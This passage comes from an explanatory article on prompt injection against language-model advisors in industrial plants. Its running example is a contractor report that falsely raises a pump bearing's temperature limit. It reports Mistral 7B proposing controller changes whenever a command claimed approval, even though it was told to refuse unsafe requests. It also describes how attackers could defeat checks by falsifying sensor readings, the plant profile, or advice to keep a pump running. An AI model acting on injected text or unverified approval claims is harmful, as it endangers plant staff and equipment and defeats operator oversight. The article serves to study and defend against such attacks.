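Filters designed to flag harmful text did poorly, as expected, because the safety of some commands depends on the state of the plant. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 such commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. In another test, Mistral 7B translated commands into proposed controller changes. It proposed a change for all ten commands that claimed someone had approved the action, even when its instructions told it to refuse unsafe requests. An injected shift note could exploit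 the same weakness.

These scores are weak evidence of how the models a plant might buy in late 2026 would perform. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, although the rules for one system came from a real controller. They executed none of the commands and supplied only clean, complete and current readings. The argument does not depend on the scores, because even a better model cannot distinguish between two identical inputs.

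The tool's actual answer at 02:30 gave the temperature as 96 °C, so a text checker given the 95 °C limit could have rejected it. But the checker would have relied on the manipulated tool for the reading. If the contractor had written that the sensor reads ten degrees too high, the tool might have reported 86 °C. Taukoor and colleagues therefore want the plant's state to come from a validated source, not from a claim in the text.

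### The tests in a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) provide the model results that the white paper lacks. They simulated a reactor and distillation column and gave agents 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank. The agents could change setpoints and start standby equipment. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios stopped the plant.

The researchers compared several ways of checking each proposed action, including a second call to the same language model, the first four tests of ADMITBench, and the first five. The fifth test used a 30-minute simulation to check the action's physical consequences. The table gives the number of plant stops under the second of the two procedures they tried.

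| Model | No check | Second model call | First four tests | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 9 |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited, and part of its gain may have come from having to fill in the record. When a single pump failed, Llama with the first four tests started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, but without any check it did nothing. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. The simulated plant was also paused while the models worked.

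None of these runs included an injection, so they measure how well the tests handle a model's own mistakes. The design is still relevant to attacks because the software keeps a ledger of trusted evidence, including measurements, alarms and pump states. It treats a language model's diagnosis only as a hypothesis, which cannot serve as required evidence. The ledger follows the white paper's principle that trust in evidence should depend on its source, not on the model's description of it. CaMeL's provenance tags are based on the same idea.

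Vyas and Mercangöz also had a test agent make deliberately bad proposals in the 20 scenarios. The tests blocked it in 12. In four of those, the agent tried to bypass a protective function, in six it asked for emergency measures without the required evidence, and in two it skipped steps in a procedure.

### What the check does for pump A

The consequence test in the simulated plant uses a safety margin that is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. For the bearing, the margin is the limit minus the temperature, divided by the limit minus the normal 70 °C. At 96 °C, with the true limit of 95 °C, the margin is (95 − 96) / (95 − 70) = −0.04. If the bearing keeps warming by one degree every five minutes, it will reach 102 °C in half an hour, and the margin will fall to −0.28. The check therefore rejects the advice, even though the model accepted the whole March report as true.

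The result depends on where the limit comes from. With the contractor's 110 °C, the margin is (110 − 96) / (110 − 70) = 0.35 now and 0.20 in half an hour, so the same check approves the advice. The software can use a live reading to detect the false limit only if it has the true limit to compare the reading with.

The tests also have trouble with advice to do nothing. In the simulated plant, the software issues no new command when the tests reject every proposal. That is a sensible default for an agent, but at pump A the pump then keeps running, which is what the attacker wanted. Another part of the consequence test rejects actions that are much worse than no action, so it can never catch advice to do nothing. The owner therefore has to treat "keep running" as an action with its own time limit and set a different fallback, such as displaying the approved procedure and calling the engineer.

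The check must also run before the answer reaches the operator. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that a correctly built gate outside the model will never execute a forbidden action, whatever text the model produces. It adds that the model may still suggest unsafe actions in text, and an operator could carry those out. The display should therefore take the recommendation from the record that passed the check, not from the model's prose, because an injected prompt could make the model enter one action in the record and recommend another in the prose.

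A simpler version of such a check is already used in industrial maintenance. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a deployed tool that rates the condition of equipment. Its software compares the language model's rating with one based on fixed rules, and its developers use the disagreements to find reasoning errors.

### How an attacker could still succeed

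An attacker who can falsify the data used by the check can defeat it. An intruder in the OT network could alter the temperature reading before it reaches the checking software, as Stuxnet did with pressure readings. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated interlocks avoid this problem because they use the true physical state even when a sensor is wrong. Protection in a real plant has to rely on sensors, so owners can only make it harder to falsify all of them at once.

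The profile is an easier target for an attacker who can only write documents. Engineers would have to collect its limits from manuals, procedures and change records, and might use a language model to extract them. If that model read the March report, 110 °C could enter the profile as the approved limit. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) says that current extraction methods still need human review for anything critical to safety.

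Actions within the permitted limits can also cause harm. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a tank that collects condensed liquid was leaking. An agent whose proposals were checked only for format and range lowered the tank's target level. The new target was within the allowed range, but the plant then drew off more liquid and tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 with no agent. The agent made this mistake without being attacked, but an attacker could inject an instruction to make the same change.

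At pump A, the contractor could have written that the overhauled bearing normally runs at 88 °C. That is below the 90 °C alarm, so a check against the alarm and shutdown limits would pass while the bearing wore out early. A rule that compared the temperature with last summer's values would catch the change, if someone had included it. Even a good simulation would miss the false claim about a new bearing, because postponing an inspection has no effect in the next 30 minutes.

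Limits on setpoint changes can at least slow an agent down. In Joo and Kim's plant, the software that checks these changes limits the size of each one and the total change per hour, requires a wait between changes, and takes into account whether a person has recently written a value to the plant's controls. An attacker would need many accepted commands to move a setpoint far, which gives staff more chances to notice. These limits do not protect a person from a single piece of bad advice.

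### Interlocks and permissives

Plants have used state-dependent checks for decades. An interlock stops equipment or blocks a command when a dangerous condition occurs. A permissive is a condition that must be true before equipment can start, such as a closed guard or enough liquid in a tank. Both are usually short pieces of logic in a controller and take no input from documents, so injected text cannot affect them. They also work whether a command comes from an agent, a deceived operator or someone who made a mistake.

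Checks like these give similar protection when placed around a language model. *APEXA* (2026) describes an AI system at a synchrotron, a research machine that produces intense X-rays. Software applies fixed rules to check the range, speed and duration of every motor command. The developers tested these checks on simulated equipment with four commercial models to confirm that the protection did not depend on the model giving the commands.

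If the power station's engineers can write a rule that the bearing must not exceed 95 °C, they could program the controller to stop the pump above that temperature. This would protect against the contractor's report, a typing error and a careless operator without an AI checker. Vyas, Gill and colleagues similarly advise against using their own framework where a set of rules already covers the problem. For a single shutdown limit, an interlock is probably the better choice.

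But owners sometimes have good reasons to leave the decision to a person. With pump B disassembled, an automatic stop would cut the station's output, and a faulty sensor could trigger one unnecessarily. An action check can warn the operator, require a second reading or call an engineer without stopping anything. It can also cover things that ordinary interlocks do not, such as whether the advice follows the procedure and who has to approve it. It should supplement interlocks and safety instrumented systems and be unable to override them.

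### What a profile costs

These checks all rely on a correct description of the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues call this knowledge "the dominant deployment cost". In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the same group notes that the information is scattered over diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and procedures. Neither paper estimates the hours or money needed to compile it.

Describing one reactor and one column in the simulated plant took 680 items and 1,157 links between them, covering 22 alarms, 11 interlocks and 37 rules for what the interlocks do. The researchers could generate much of this description from the simulator's own definitions, which a real plant does not have. Engineers could get the control logic with little effort from an authoritative export like the one Fu and Gabriel used, but they would still have to add the hazards, procedures and permissions.

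The checks add little delay or expense by comparison. With GPT-5 nano, the average decision took 8 seconds without a check, 28 seconds with the first four tests and 99 seconds with all five. Pump A's bearing would warm by about a third of a degree in 99 seconds. The company charged $1.58 for all 100 runs with that model.

Maintaining the plant profile is likely to take more work over time. Vyas, Gill and colleagues describe creating it as a one-time task, which seems optimistic for a plant that replaces equipment and revises its limits. If engineers properly raised the bearing's limit to 100 °C and nobody updated the profile, the software would reject correct advice at 96 °C. Operators who saw this happen a few times might start to ignore the warnings. The safest arrangement is to include the profile in the plant's process for approving changes, so that a new limit takes effect in the procedure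 and the profile at the same time.

A profile can also block good advice if its limits leave too little room for normal operation. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a gate with nine constraints on a simulated column. Of its 590 interventions, 534 arose because the plant's operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, which made a well-behaved operating point unusable. The gate was still worth keeping because it also corrected 318 harmful proposals. The engineers who set the targets and those who write the profile have to agree on a margin between the targets and the safety limits.

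A small waterworks could start with its shutdown limits and the related procedures, and require the tool to pass any other safety question to an engineer. That would cover the attack on pump A, but not a fault like the leaking tank, where the danger depends on how several pieces of equipment affect one another.
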